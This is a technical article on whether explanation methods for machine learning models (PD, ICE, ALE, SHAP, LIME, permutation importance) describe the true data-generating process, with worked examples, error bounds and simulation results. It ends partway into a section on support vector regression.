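# When Explanations of a Fitted Model Describe the Process Behind the Data

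## The process, the fitted model and the explanation

Machine learning models predict an outcome from a set of inputs, called features. For example, a model might predict a patient's risk of heart disease from age and test results. Many of the more accurate models, such as random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees) and neural networks, have no parameters that a person can interpret directly. Statisticians and computer scientists have therefore developed explanation methods, which probe a fitted model from outside and summarise how its predictions depend on each feature. Scientists use these summaries to learn about diseases or fish stocks as well as about the model itself.

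That use involves three steps. A process in the world produces data, an algorithm fits a model to the data, and an explanation method summarises the model's predictions. Something can go wrong at each step, so it helps to define the steps separately.

### From the process to the fitted model

The data-generating process is whatever in the world produced the features and the outcome. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, work with a dataset of 270 patients, 13 features and one outcome, the presence or absence of heart disease. The process behind it includes human physiology, the measuring instruments and the route by which these patients came into the study. Mathematically, the process is a joint probability distribution of the features $X$ and the outcome $Y$. Its most useful summary for prediction is the regression function

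$$f(x) = E[Y \mid X = x],$$

the true average outcome among all cases with feature values $x$. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 and 0, $f(x)$ is the probability of a yes.

Single outcomes scatter around this average, so that $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero at every $x$. The noise is irreducible, so even someone who knew $f$ exactly would miss individual outcomes by $\varepsilon$. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) includes a simulation in which the outcome was $X_1 + X_2^2$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. No model could explain more than 97.2% of the variance, and a well-tuned neural network came very close to that limit. Apley could compute the limit because he had written the process himself. With real data the limit is unknown, so nobody can say for certain that a model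 leaves no room for improvement.

A learning algorithm takes a sample of cases, the training data, and returns a fitted model $\hat f$ (read "f-hat"), usually by making the prediction errors on those cases small. Another sample from the same process would give a somewhat different $\hat f$. Some algorithms can also return a different $\hat f$ when rerun on the same sample, because training involves chance, such as the random starting weights of a neural network.

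Errors on the training data are a poor guide to the quality of $\hat f$. A decision tree that grows until every training case has its own branch predicts all of them perfectly but may still fail on the next patient. Analysts therefore hold back some cases as test data and call the average error on them the test error. A model underfits when it is too simple for the regression function, and its error is then high on both training and test data. It overfits when it has adapted to chance patterns in the training sample, and its training error is then typically low and its test error much higher. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) shows both on data simulated from $Y = X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2 + \varepsilon$. A linear regression underfitted and a random forest overfitted. A support vector machine, which predicts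 with a weighted sum of similarities to some of the training cases, had low error on both training and test data.

### Effect curves: PD, ICE and ALE

Explanation methods report two kinds of quantity. A feature effect is the direction and size of the change in an output as one feature changes. Feature importance is how much a feature contributes to the model's accuracy or to the variation of its predictions. Importance has no direction, so a feature can be very important whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

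The best-known effect curve is partial dependence (PD), which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. For feature $j$ and a value $v$,

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = E[\hat f(v, X_{-j})] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f(v, x_{-j}^{(i)}),$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other features and $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ for their values in case $i$. To compute it, the analyst picks a value $v$, writes it into the column of feature $j$ for every case, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model on the altered table and averages the predictions. Repeating this over a grid of values gives the curve.

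This example can be worked by hand with a table of three cases. Suppose a model predicts a plant's weekly growth in millimetres from the number of waterings $x_1$ and the doses of fertiliser $x_2$, with the fitted function $\hat f(x_1, x_2) = 3 + x_1x_2$.

| Plant | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction with $x_1$ set to 1 | with $x_1$ set to 2 | with $x_1$ set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
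| B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Average (PD) | | | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The PD curve for watering is a straight line through 5, 7 and 9. Six of the nine predictions used to compute it are for plants that are not in the data, such as one with three waterings and no fertiliser. A later section covers the problems this can cause.

Each row of the table is a curve for a single case. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named these curves individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The ICE curve of case $i$ is $\hat f(v, x_{-j}^{(i)})$ as $v$ varies, and PD is the average of all ICE curves. In the table, watering has no effect for plant A and a large effect for plant C, a difference that is not visible in the average.

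The averaging can even make a feature that matters look irrelevant. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases from a process in which the outcome falls by 5 for each unit of $X_2$ when a third feature $X_3$ is negative, and rises by 5 otherwise. Each condition held for about half of the cases. They fitted a boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its PD curve for $X_2$ was almost flat, but the ICE curves formed two groups, one rising and one falling.

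Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley proposed as an alternative to PD, use only small changes close to the observed cases. The definition for a smooth model is

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(v) = \int_{z_0}^{v} E\left[\frac{\partial \hat f(X)}{\partial X_j} \,\middle|\, X_j = z\right] dz - \text{constant},$$

with $z_0$ near the lowest observed value. In words, take the slope of the prediction in feature $j$, average it over the cases that really have $X_j$ near $z$, and add up these average slopes from the bottom of the range to $v$. The constant shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

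In practice, software replaces the slopes by differences, which also makes the method work for tree models, whose predictions move in steps:

1. Cut the range of the feature at points $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$, usually so that each interval holds about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in interval $m$, predict twice, once with the feature at the upper edge $z_m$ and once at the lower edge $z_{m-1}$, and take the difference.
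3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the left, and subtract the mean height of the curve over all cases.

Before the final subtraction, the height at edge $z_k$ is therefore

$$\sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_m} \sum_{i \text{ in interval } m} \left( \hat f(z_m, x_{-j}^{(i)}) - \hat f(z_{m-1}, x_{-j}^{(i)}) \right),$$

where $n_m$ is the number of cases in interval $m$. For the plants, take the intervals from 1 to 2, with A and B in it, and from 2 to 3, with C. Going from one watering to two changes the prediction by 0 for A and by 2 for B, on average 1. Going from two to three changes it by 4 for C. The curve runs through 0, 1 and 5, or through −2, −1 and 3 after centring. PD, centred the same way, runs through −2, 0 and 2. Both curves describe the same model without error. They differ because the plants with the most water also get the most fertiliser,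 so that the upper end of the ALE curve reflects only the steep response of plants like C.

A simpler way to stay near the data would be to average the predictions themselves among cases with $X_j$ near $v$. Apley rejects this because the curve would then include the effects of other features. If the model is $x_1 + x_2^2$ and the two features are correlated, the average near $v$ is $v$ plus the average of $x_2^2$ there. The $x_2^2$ term cancels in the differences of step 2. ALE also takes less computation, since it needs two predictions per case however fine the intervals, while PD on a grid of 50 values needs 50.

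### SHAP, LIME and permutation importance

SHAP divides a single prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its players. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when only the features in a set $S$ are known to have the values of the case in question. With $p$ features, the share of feature $j$ is

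$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{r} \Big( v\big(B_r \cup \{j\}\big) - v\big(B_r\big) \Big),$$

where $r$ runs through all $p!$ orders in which the features could become known, and $B_r$ is the set of features already known when the turn of feature $j$ comes. The share is thus the change in the average prediction when feature $j$ becomes known, averaged over all these orders. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the base value, which is the average prediction when no feature is known. For plant C the base value is 8⅓, watering contributes 2⅓ and fertiliser 4⅓, and the sum is the prediction of 15. (Here the unknown feature varies over all three plants, whatever the value of the known one.) SHAP values are effects, with a sign. Analysts also average their absolute sizes over many cases and use the result as a measure of importance.

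LIME also explains one prediction at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed fitting a simple model, typically a linear one, to the complex model $\hat f$ in a neighbourhood around the case. The software creates altered copies of the case, runs the complex model on each, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises $L(\hat f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$, where $L$ is the weighted disagreement between the two models, $\pi$ the closeness weights and $\Omega$ a penalty for the complexity of $g$. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. They depend on the size of the neighbourhood, and Wright and colleagues note that it is very difficult to choose a suitable one.

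Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. The analyst computes the model's average error, shuffles the values of feature $j$ among the cases to break their link with the outcome, and computes the error again. The importance is the increase in error, expressed as a difference or a ratio. In the heart disease data, Wright and colleagues found that shuffling the number of major blood vessels visible on an X-ray raised a random forest's classification error by about 87%. Of the methods here, only this one compares predictions with outcomes, so it matters whether the cases come from the training data or the test data.

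### Two standards of correctness

An explanation is faithful to the model if it correctly describes how $\hat f$ behaves, and it agrees with the process if it correctly describes $f$, or more generally the distribution that produced the data. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two notions of ground truth in the same way, and observe that most tests of explanation methods use the model's behaviour as the reference. Under such a test, a method is correct to report a model's reliance on a meaningless correlation.

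To judge whether an explanation agrees with the process, one needs a target to compare it with. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, define this target by applying the same method to the regression function $f$ instead of the fitted model $\hat f$, so the true PD curve is $E[f(v, X_{-j})]$. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, extend this definition to ALE. They treat the curves that software draws as estimates of these true effects, with errors that can be analysed like those of any other estimate. In practice $f$ is unknown, so the estimated and true curves can be compared directly only in simulations.

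In Wright and colleagues' random forest for the heart disease study, the PD curve for age falls between 30 and 43 and climbs most steeply between 52 and 60. There is no reason to doubt the curve as a description of the forest, but the early fall makes little medical sense as a statement about people. Wright and colleagues point to the small number of patients under 40, and to a higher rate of disease among the young patients in the study than in the general public, probably because of how patients entered it. The higher rate is not a fault of the model, because the process that produced these data differs from the one that most readers have in mind.

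*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that which standard matters depends on how the explanation will be used. It compares two versions of SHAP that differ in how $v(S)$ treats the unknown features. The interventional version lets them vary independently of the known features, and a feature that the model never uses gets no credit. The observational version lets them vary as they do among cases with the same known values, so an unused feature can get credit through its correlation with a used one. In a linear model of mortality that did not include body mass index, the index received no credit under the interventional version and some under the observational one.

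Chen and colleagues then compared the two versions on two tasks. On loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which makes it more useful to a rejected applicant who needs to lower this particular model's prediction. For the second task, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational SHAP spreads credit across correlated features, so it recovered some of the dropped genes. But it still averages the predictions of $\hat f$, including their errors, so it does not describe the process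 directly.

The two standards differ most clearly when no feature is related to the outcome. In their pitfalls paper, Molnar and colleagues simulated 20 features and an outcome that was independent of all of them. The regression function is then a constant, and the best possible model predicts the average outcome for everyone. They fitted XGBoost, a boosted tree program, to a small sample with its default settings, and it overfitted. The mean absolute SHAP values were clearly above zero for several features. Permutation importance on test data was about zero for all 20.

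Both results are correct. The model's predictions change when the noise features change, so SHAP is faithful to the model. Using those features does not help on new cases, and permutation importance reflects that. It would be a mistake to read the SHAP chart as a list of things that influence the outcome. Permutation importance happens to match the process here, but it is also a property of one model, and a feature that influences the outcome scores zero if the model does not use it.

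### The claim under examination

Cases like this one lead Molnar and colleagues to warn that, when the aim is to learn about the process, "an interpretation can only be as good as its underlying model". Their simulation with three learners is consistent with this warning. The underfitted linear regression produced straight PD curves where the true curves bend, and the overfitted forest produced jagged ones. The support vector machine, the model with low error on both samples, produced the PD curves closest to the true ones.

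This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it combines two questions that may have different answers. One is whether a model must be accurate to give a correct explanation of the process. The plant table gives a reason to doubt that it must. Suppose that fertiliser does nothing and the regression function is $f(x_1, x_2) = 3 + 2x_1$. The fitted model is then badly wrong, since it predicts 3 for plant A, where the true average is 5, and 15 for plant C, where the true average is 9. Yet its PD curve for watering matches the true one exactly, running through 5, 7 and 9. Its ALE curve is still wrong, since it is bent and the true one is straight.

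An accurate model does not guarantee that an explanation describes the process. In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the opposite slopes cancel in the regression function $f$ itself, so even a model that reproduced $f$ perfectly would have an exactly flat PD curve for a feature that every outcome depends on.

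## How errors in the model pass into the explanation

At each combination of feature values $x$, a fitted model has an error $e(x) = \hat f(x) - f(x)$, the gap between its prediction and the true average outcome. An effect curve combines predictions from many such points, so it combines their errors too. The combined error can be much smaller or much larger than the model's typical error, depending on the explanation method and how strongly the features depend on each other.

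### The error of a PD curve

The target is the true effect as Molnar and colleagues define it, which for PD is $\mathrm{PD}_f(v) = E[f(v, X_{-j})]$. Subtracting it from the model's curve leaves

$$\mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}(v) - \mathrm{PD}_f(v) = E[e(v, X_{-j})].$$

The error of the PD curve at $v$ is therefore the model's error averaged over the other features. Errors in opposite directions cancel, which is why the wrong model of plant growth had the right PD curve for watering. The true function there was $3 + 2x_1$ and the fitted one was $3 + x_1x_2$, so $e = x_1(x_2 - 2)$. With three waterings, the prediction is 6 too low for plant A, correct for plant B and 6 too high for plant C.

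How bad can the curve be if the errors do not cancel? The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. Applied to the errors at one value $v$, it gives

$$\big(E[e(v, X_{-j})]\big)^2 \le E\big[e(v, X_{-j})^2\big].$$

The next step is to average both sides over the values $v$ that feature $j$ takes in the population. The left side becomes the mean squared error of the PD curve. The right side becomes the mean squared error of the model over artificial cases, which take feature $j$ from one real case and all other features from another. If feature $j$ is independent of the others, these artificial cases have the same distribution as real ones, and so

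$$E\big[(\mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}(X_j) - \mathrm{PD}_f(X_j))^2\big] \le E[e(X)^2] = E[(Y - \hat f(X))^2] - E[\varepsilon^2].$$

The last expression is the expected squared error on new cases minus the part that comes from noise. With independent features, the test error therefore limits the error of the PD curve. If a model explains 90% of the variance of the outcome on test data, its mean squared test error is 10% of that variance, so the typical error of any PD curve is at most $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ standard deviations of the outcome. This bound is useful for a feature with a strong effect, but for a weak feature it may be more than the full height of the true curve. The bound is also an average over $v$, so the curve can be much further off at rare values.

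The argument fails when features depend on each other, because the artificial cases no longer resemble the real ones. Take two features that are copies of the same measurement, so that $x_1 = x_2$ in every case, and compare the models

$$\hat f(x) + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

for different values of $c$. All of them make the same predictions for every real case and have the same test error. But the PD curve for $x_1$ becomes steeper by $c$, and $c$ can be any number. In this extreme situation even the target is in doubt. As Molnar and colleagues point out in the published version of their paper, $f$ is an average over cases with given feature values, so it has no definition where such cases cannot occur, and the true PD curve may not exist.

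When the features are less strongly dependent, the true partial dependence (PD) curve exists, and the error in the estimated curve can sometimes be bounded. The mean squared PD error is at most the model's mean squared error multiplied by the largest ratio of the artificial cases' density to the real cases' density. For two normally distributed features with any correlation, this ratio has no upper limit. The curve may still be good, but a low test error does not guarantee it.

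The curve that Apley rejected, which plots the average prediction among cases with $X_j$ near $v$, has the most reliable guarantee. It uses only real cases, so Jensen's inequality bounds its error by the model's error however the features depend on each other. But the guarantee is for a target that includes the effects of correlated features, which is usually not what the analyst wants to know.

### Slopes are harder to recover than levels

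ALE stays closer to the data than PD, but it works with changes in the prediction, and a model can have accurate predictions with very inaccurate slopes. To see this, add a small, fast wave to the regression function:

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + a \sin(k x_j), \qquad \frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + a k \cos(k x_j).$$

The predictions are off by at most $a$, but the slopes are off by up to $ak$. With $a = 0.01$ and $k = 1{,}000$, no prediction is wrong by more than 0.01, but some slopes are wrong by 10. The wave adds only about $a^2/2 = 0.00005$ to the mean squared error, which is too little to detect with any realistic test set. A reader who reads the slope at one point from a plot can therefore be badly wrong. The total change between two distant points is much more reliable, since it is off by at most $2a$.

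ALE adds up slopes over a distance, so it removes this problem. The slope errors $ak\cos(kx_j)$ add up to $a\sin(kx_j)$ again, up to a constant, and the ALE curve is about as accurate as the predictions. ALE is much less accurate when the wave runs along the difference between two correlated features. Let $X_1$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let $X_2$ be $X_1$ plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, and let the model's error be $0.1 \sin(10(x_1 - x_2))$. The typical prediction error on real cases is about 0.07. Most real cases have $x_1$ close to $x_2$, where the wave rises with $x_1$, so most of the slope errors are positive and do not cancel. The average slope is too high by 0.61 at every value of $x_1$, so the ALE curve's error grows to 0.61 across the range. The PD curve averages over the peaks and troughs of the wave and is off by only about 0.01.

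ALE does not solve the duplicated-feature problem either. The slope of $c(x_1 - x_2)$ in $x_1$ is $c$ everywhere, including right next to the data. ALE's short steps stay closer to the real cases, but any step that changes only one feature still leaves the line on which those cases lie.

### Worst-case bounds

These examples are instances of general limits on how far a curve can move. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, derive such limits for changes in the model and for changes in the data. If one model $\hat f$ replaces another model $g$ and the data stay the same, then

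$$|\mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}(v) - \mathrm{PD}_g(v)| \le \max_x |\hat f(x) - g(x)|,$$

$$|\mathrm{ALE}_{\hat f}(v) - \mathrm{ALE}_g(v)| \le (v - z_0)\,\max_x \left|\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_j}(x) - \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j}(x)\right|,$$

where $z_0$ is the lower end of the feature's range and the ALE curves are not yet centred. An average cannot change by more than the largest change in the things averaged, which gives the inequality for PD. For ALE the same holds for the average slopes, and the distance $v - z_0$ comes from adding them up. Setting $g = f$ turns both into limits on the distance from the true effect. They need no independence between the features, but they require the largest error anywhere, including at combinations of values that never occur, and a test set cannot supply that number.

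When the data change and the model stays the same, the limits depend on the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If no prediction exceeds $B$ in absolute size and the distance for the other features is $d$, the PD curve moves by at most $2Bd$. For ALE, the limit is $2Ld(v - z_0)$, where $L$ is the largest slope and $d$ is now the distance for the other features among cases with the same $X_j$. The ALE limit is of no use for decision trees, because their predictions jump and have no largest slope.

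Baniecki and colleagues also measured how much the curves change in practice. On diabetes data, a search algorithm could usually change a neural network's effect curves drastically by altering two important features. The same attack had much less success on a synthetic dataset. In another experiment, they took networks trained on six datasets and added random noise to their weights, one layer after another. On a census dataset, this lowered the network's accuracy from 85% to 75%. The ALE curves changed significantly less than the PD curves, although the theoretical limit for ALE can be much wider. The researchers count this against ALE, because an explanation should change when someone damages the model it describes.

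### SHAP values and importance scores

As with PD, the SHAP value of a feature under $\hat f$ is its SHAP value under $f$ plus its SHAP value under the error function $e$. Averages of absolute SHAP values do not add in this way, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. In the earlier example with 20 irrelevant features, $f$ was constant, so the true SHAP values were all zero and the chart showed only the SHAP values of the error.

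Permutation importance behaves differently again. Molnar and colleagues analyse a version that replaces feature $j$ with a random value drawn from cases with the same values of the other features. For squared error, their result implies that the expected importance on new cases is

$$2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), \hat f(X) \mid X_{-j})\big],$$

twice the covariance between the true function and the model as feature $j$ varies and the others stay fixed. The true importance has $f$ in place of $\hat f$. If $f$ does not depend on the feature, the covariance is zero, whatever the model has learned from noise. If the truth is $f = x$ and the model exaggerates it to $\hat f = 2x$, the importance score is twice the true one, although the model is less accurate than $f$. An importance score can therefore be too high as well as too low.

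### Four sources of error in an estimated curve

The derivations so far compare one fitted model with $f$ and assume exact averages over the population. In practice the model depends on the training sample, and software computes the curve from a limited number of cases. Heiß and colleagues account for both by imagining many repetitions, each with a new training run and new data for drawing the curve. At any value $v$, the mean squared error of the curve is then

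$$(\text{model bias} + \text{estimation bias})^2 + \text{model variance} + \text{estimation variance}.$$

- Model bias is the average distance between the exact curves of the fitted models and the true effect.
- Estimation bias is the average distance between the curve that the software draws and the exact curve of the same model.
- Model variance is the scatter of the curves from one training run to another.
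- Estimation variance is the scatter that remains for a fixed model when different cases serve to draw the curve.

For PD, model bias is the learner's bias averaged over the other features. Molnar and colleagues showed that an unbiased learner, whose predictions are correct on average over training runs at every $x$, therefore has unbiased PD curves. Unbiasedness is a demanding condition, since a linear regression violates it whenever the true relationship is curved, and methods such as the lasso deliberately accept some bias to reduce variance. Molnar and colleagues call it a critical assumption and note that it is difficult to test. They construct confidence intervals by refitting the model on resampled data, which captures variance but not bias.

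Estimation bias is zero for PD if the curve is computed from held-out cases. There is no such proof for training cases, because the model was fitted to the same cases used to compute the curve. Model variance is at most the average variance of the individual predictions, again by Jensen's inequality.

The estimation variance of PD is the variance of the ICE curves at $v$ divided by the number of cases $n$. After centring, only differences in the shape of the ICE curves matter, and these come from interactions. In the plant table, the curves for watering had slopes of 0, 2 and 4, so the PD curve depends heavily on which plants are in the sample. If every plant had a slope of 2, a single plant would give the same centred curve as any larger sample.

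ALE has the same four components, but they depend on differences between predictions rather than on the predictions themselves. Model bias vanishes if the learner gets the average differences right, even if the predictions are wrong. Estimation bias has two causes that PD does not share. Dividing the range into a finite number of intervals makes the curve coarser, and an interval without cases has no differences to average.

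ALE's estimation variance is also more sensitive to the amount of data. If the $n$ cases are split equally among $K$ intervals, each average uses $n/K$ cases, so its variance is $K/n$ times the variance of the differences in that interval. In a smooth model, narrower intervals have smaller differences, which makes up for having fewer cases in each. But a tree model's predictions change in steps, and narrowing the interval around a step doesn't reduce the step's height.

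### The simulation by Heiß and colleagues

To find out which components matter most, Heiß and colleagues simulated data from three processes with known regression functions:

- $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, with normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.9 between $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- $10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - \tfrac12)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5$, a standard test function, with independent, uniformly distributed features.
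- A formula from physics for the interference of two waves, with independent features.

Each process also had two features with no effect. The standard deviation of the noise was a fifth of that of the outcome, and the datasets had 1,250 or 10,000 cases. Heiß and colleagues fitted XGBoost and a generalised additive model, which adds up smooth curves for single features and, in this study, smooth surfaces for pairs of features. They used one version of each learner with well-tuned settings and one with settings that made it overfit.

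They drew the PD and ALE curves in three ways. In the first, they trained a model on all cases and drew the curve from the same cases. In the second, they trained on 80% of the cases and drew the curve from the remaining 20%. In the third, they used five-fold cross-validation, training each of five models on four fifths of the data, drawing its curve from the remaining fifth, and averaging the five curves. They repeated everything 30 times and compared the results with curves for $f$ itself, computed from 10,000 new cases.

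The following mean squared errors are for $x_1$ in the process with correlated features, for tuned models and 1,250 cases.

| Model and curve | Training data | Held-out data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, PD | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Additive model, ALE | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| XGBoost, PD | 0.281 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| XGBoost, ALE | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.032 |

The choice of learner made far more difference to the PD curve than the choice of data. The true PD curve for $x_1$ is a straight line with slope 1, and its heights have a variance of about 1, so XGBoost's error of 0.30 is large. The bias on held-out data was 0.54, and its square, 0.29, is almost all of that error. More data helped only a little, and the bias was still 0.42 with 10,000 cases.

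The additive model did well because its pairwise surface can represent the term $x_1x_2$ and extend it to combinations that are rare in the data. XGBoost has no such structure, and PD requires predictions for many cases with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$. ALE avoids most of those predictions, and its error for the same XGBoost models was six to seventeen times smaller than PD's.

A model that predicts less accurately can still give a more accurate explanation of some features. The overfitted models did worse than the tuned models on test data in all settings. In the second process, whose features are independent, their PD curves on held-out data were also worse. For $x_1$ with 1,250 cases, the error was 0.192 for overfitted XGBoost and 0.042 for tuned XGBoost. The third process also has independent features, but there, with the same amount of data, overfitted XGBoost had the worse PD curve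 for the amplitude of the first wave (an error of 0.088 against 0.040) and the better one for its phase (0.005 against 0.012). This is compatible with the bound, which limits the error of a curve but does not rank models. Results were also mixed in the first process, whose features are correlated. At 10,000 cases, the overfitted version had the better PD curve for $x_1$ (0.103 against 0.180) and the worse one for $x_2$ (0.270 against 0.123). An analyst could not have told from the test error for which of these two features the overfitted model had the better curve.

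Some analysts draw effect curves from training data because there is more of it, while others prefer held-out data because the model may have overfitted. In the study's simulations, using training data introduced negligible bias into PD, even for overfitted models. The smaller size of the held-out sample did more harm, especially to ALE. With 1,250 cases, the held-out fifth has 250. Spread over about 100 intervals, that is two or three cases per interval on average, and about eight intervals would have none by chance.

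For overfitted XGBoost in the second process, the variance of the ALE curve for $x_1$ was 4.66 on held-out data, 1.02 on training data and 0.66 with cross-validation. The corresponding variances for PD were 0.112, 0.086 and 0.046. Cross-validation helps because averaging five models reduces model variance and every case contributes to the final curve. Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data are usually safe for PD and ALE, but that cross-validation is better when the model may be overfitted.

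This advice does not apply to permutation importance, which compares predictions with outcomes already used to fit the model. The advice is also based on only two learners and at most seven features, and no theory yet explains why the bias was so small for training data.

In a final experiment, Heiß and colleagues left out the model and drew the curves directly from $f$, with samples of 10 to 1,000,000 cases. For $x_1$, which interacts with $x_2$, the PD error fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$. For $x_4$, which has no interactions, the PD error was negligible even in the smallest samples, and the ALE error became negligible once there were as many cases as intervals. Drawing the curve from a larger sample therefore removes estimation error quickly but does not affect the model's bias.

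### A wrong model with the right curve

It may seem that cancelling errors are a curiosity of tiny examples like the plant table. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, works through a case in which they arise from ordinary linear regression. The regression function is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2.$$

Both features are normally distributed. $X_1$ has mean 10 and variance 4, $X_2$ has mean 50 and variance 25, and their correlation is −0.9. At least three curves could be called the effect of $x_2$.

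PD uses the overall average of $x_1$, which is 10, at every value of $x_2$, so the true curve is $200 + 10 - 0.5x_2 + x_2 = 210 + 0.5x_2$. The other two curves use the average of $X_1$ among cases with a given $x_2$, which is $28 - 0.36x_2$. The slope of $f$ in $x_2$ is $-0.5 + 0.1x_1$, and its average among those cases is $2.3 - 0.036x_2$. Adding up these slopes gives the true ALE curve, $2.3x_2 - 0.018x_2^2$ plus a constant. The marginal curve is the average outcome among those cases, so substituting $28 - 0.36x_2$ for $x_1$ in $f$ gives $228 + 1.94x_2 - 0.036x_2^2$.

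| $x_2$ | PD | ALE, shifted to equal PD at 50 | Marginal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 230 | 228.2 | 248 |
| 50 | 235 | 235 | 235 |
| 60 | 240 | 238.2 | 214.8 |

The PD curve rises steadily with $x_2$. The ALE curve rises and then flattens, because cases with a high $x_2$ tend to have a low $x_1$, and $x_2$ has less effect when $x_1$ is low. The marginal curve falls because it also includes the loss from the lower $x_1$. The three curves differ even though all are exact and involve no model or estimation.

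Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression without the interaction term. With unlimited data, the fitted function would be $149.1 + 6x_1 + 0.5x_2$. Its PD curve for $x_2$ has the correct slope of 0.5. The curve is 0.9 too low, but centring removes this shift, and Grömping treats the overall level as unimportant for an effect plot.

The model itself is wrong almost everywhere. Its error is $-0.1(x_1 - 10)(x_2 - 50) - 0.9$, so at $x_1 = 15$ and $x_2 = 65$ the prediction is 8.4 too low. But at any fixed $x_2$, the product term averages to zero over the distribution of $X_1$, leaving an average error of $-0.9$.

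The errors do not cancel for ALE. The fitted curve is a straight line with slope 0.5, while the true slope is 0.86 at $x_2 = 40$ and 0.14 at $x_2 = 60$. In Grömping's simulated data with 2,000 cases, the model without the interaction explained 94.4% of the variance and the correct model 96.2%. Omitting the interaction thus reduced accuracy only slightly and left one kind of curve intact, but it removed the curvature from the ALE curve.

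The exact match for PD depends on the features being normally distributed. With skewed features, leaving out the interaction would generally change the coefficient of $x_2$ as well. The example shows that a summary can be correct even when the model is not, but analysts would need to know $f$ to see that the errors cancel.

Grömping also uses the example to argue that PD is the better target. She thinks a main effect should not change with the correlation between features, and she considers the curvature in the ALE curve a conceptual flaw similar to that of the marginal curve. Apley and his later co-author Zhu defend the curvature. They see no reason to expect the main effect to exclude an interaction with a correlated feature.

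The curves differ because each method defines the effect of $x_2$ differently. PD describes how the average outcome would change if $x_2$ changed while the distribution of $x_1$ stayed as it is in the whole population. That is a natural definition if $x_2$ can be set independently, but the result depends on unusual cases. Among cases with $x_2 = 60$, $x_1$ has a mean of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so the average value PD uses, 10, is about four standard deviations away. ALE describes the response of the cases that exist at each value of $x_2$, and its slope at 60 is correct for them. The marginal curve is the right one for predicting an outcome when only $x_2$ is known. A claim that a model has recovered the true effect is therefore incomplete without the method used to define that effect.

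## How tuning a support vector machine changes its explanations

Almost every learning algorithm has settings that the analyst must choose before training, and these choices cause part of the model's error. For a support vector machine (SVM), a few lines of algebra show how these settings change the effect curve.

### What the model computes

Support vector regression is the SVM for numerical outcomes. With the popular radial kernel, its prediction is

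$$\hat f(x) = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \exp\!\big(-\gamma \lVert x - x^{(i)} \rVert^2\big),$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th training case and $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ adds up the squared differences over all features. Each term is a bell-shaped bump around one training case. It has height 1 at the case itself and half that height at a distance of $0.83/\sqrt{\gamma}$, so a high $\gamma$ (gamma) means narrow bumps. The weight $\alpha_i$ can be positive or negative. Far from all training cases the bumps vanish and the prediction returns to the constant $\beta$, as Numata and Tanaka (2020), in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees*, point out.

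Training chooses the weights and the constant that minimise

$$\frac12 \sum_{i,l} \alpha_i \alpha_l \exp\!\big(-\gamma \lVert x^{(i)} - x^{(l)} \rVert^2\big) + C \sum_{i} \max\!\big(0,\ |y_i - \hat f(x^{(i)})| - \varepsilon\big).$$

The first part is zero for a constant function and grows as the function varies more. The second part penalises only the amount by which an error exceeds $\varepsilon$ (epsilon, which here is a setting and not the noise). Training cases whose error is smaller than $\varepsilon$ lie inside a band around the function and add no penalty.

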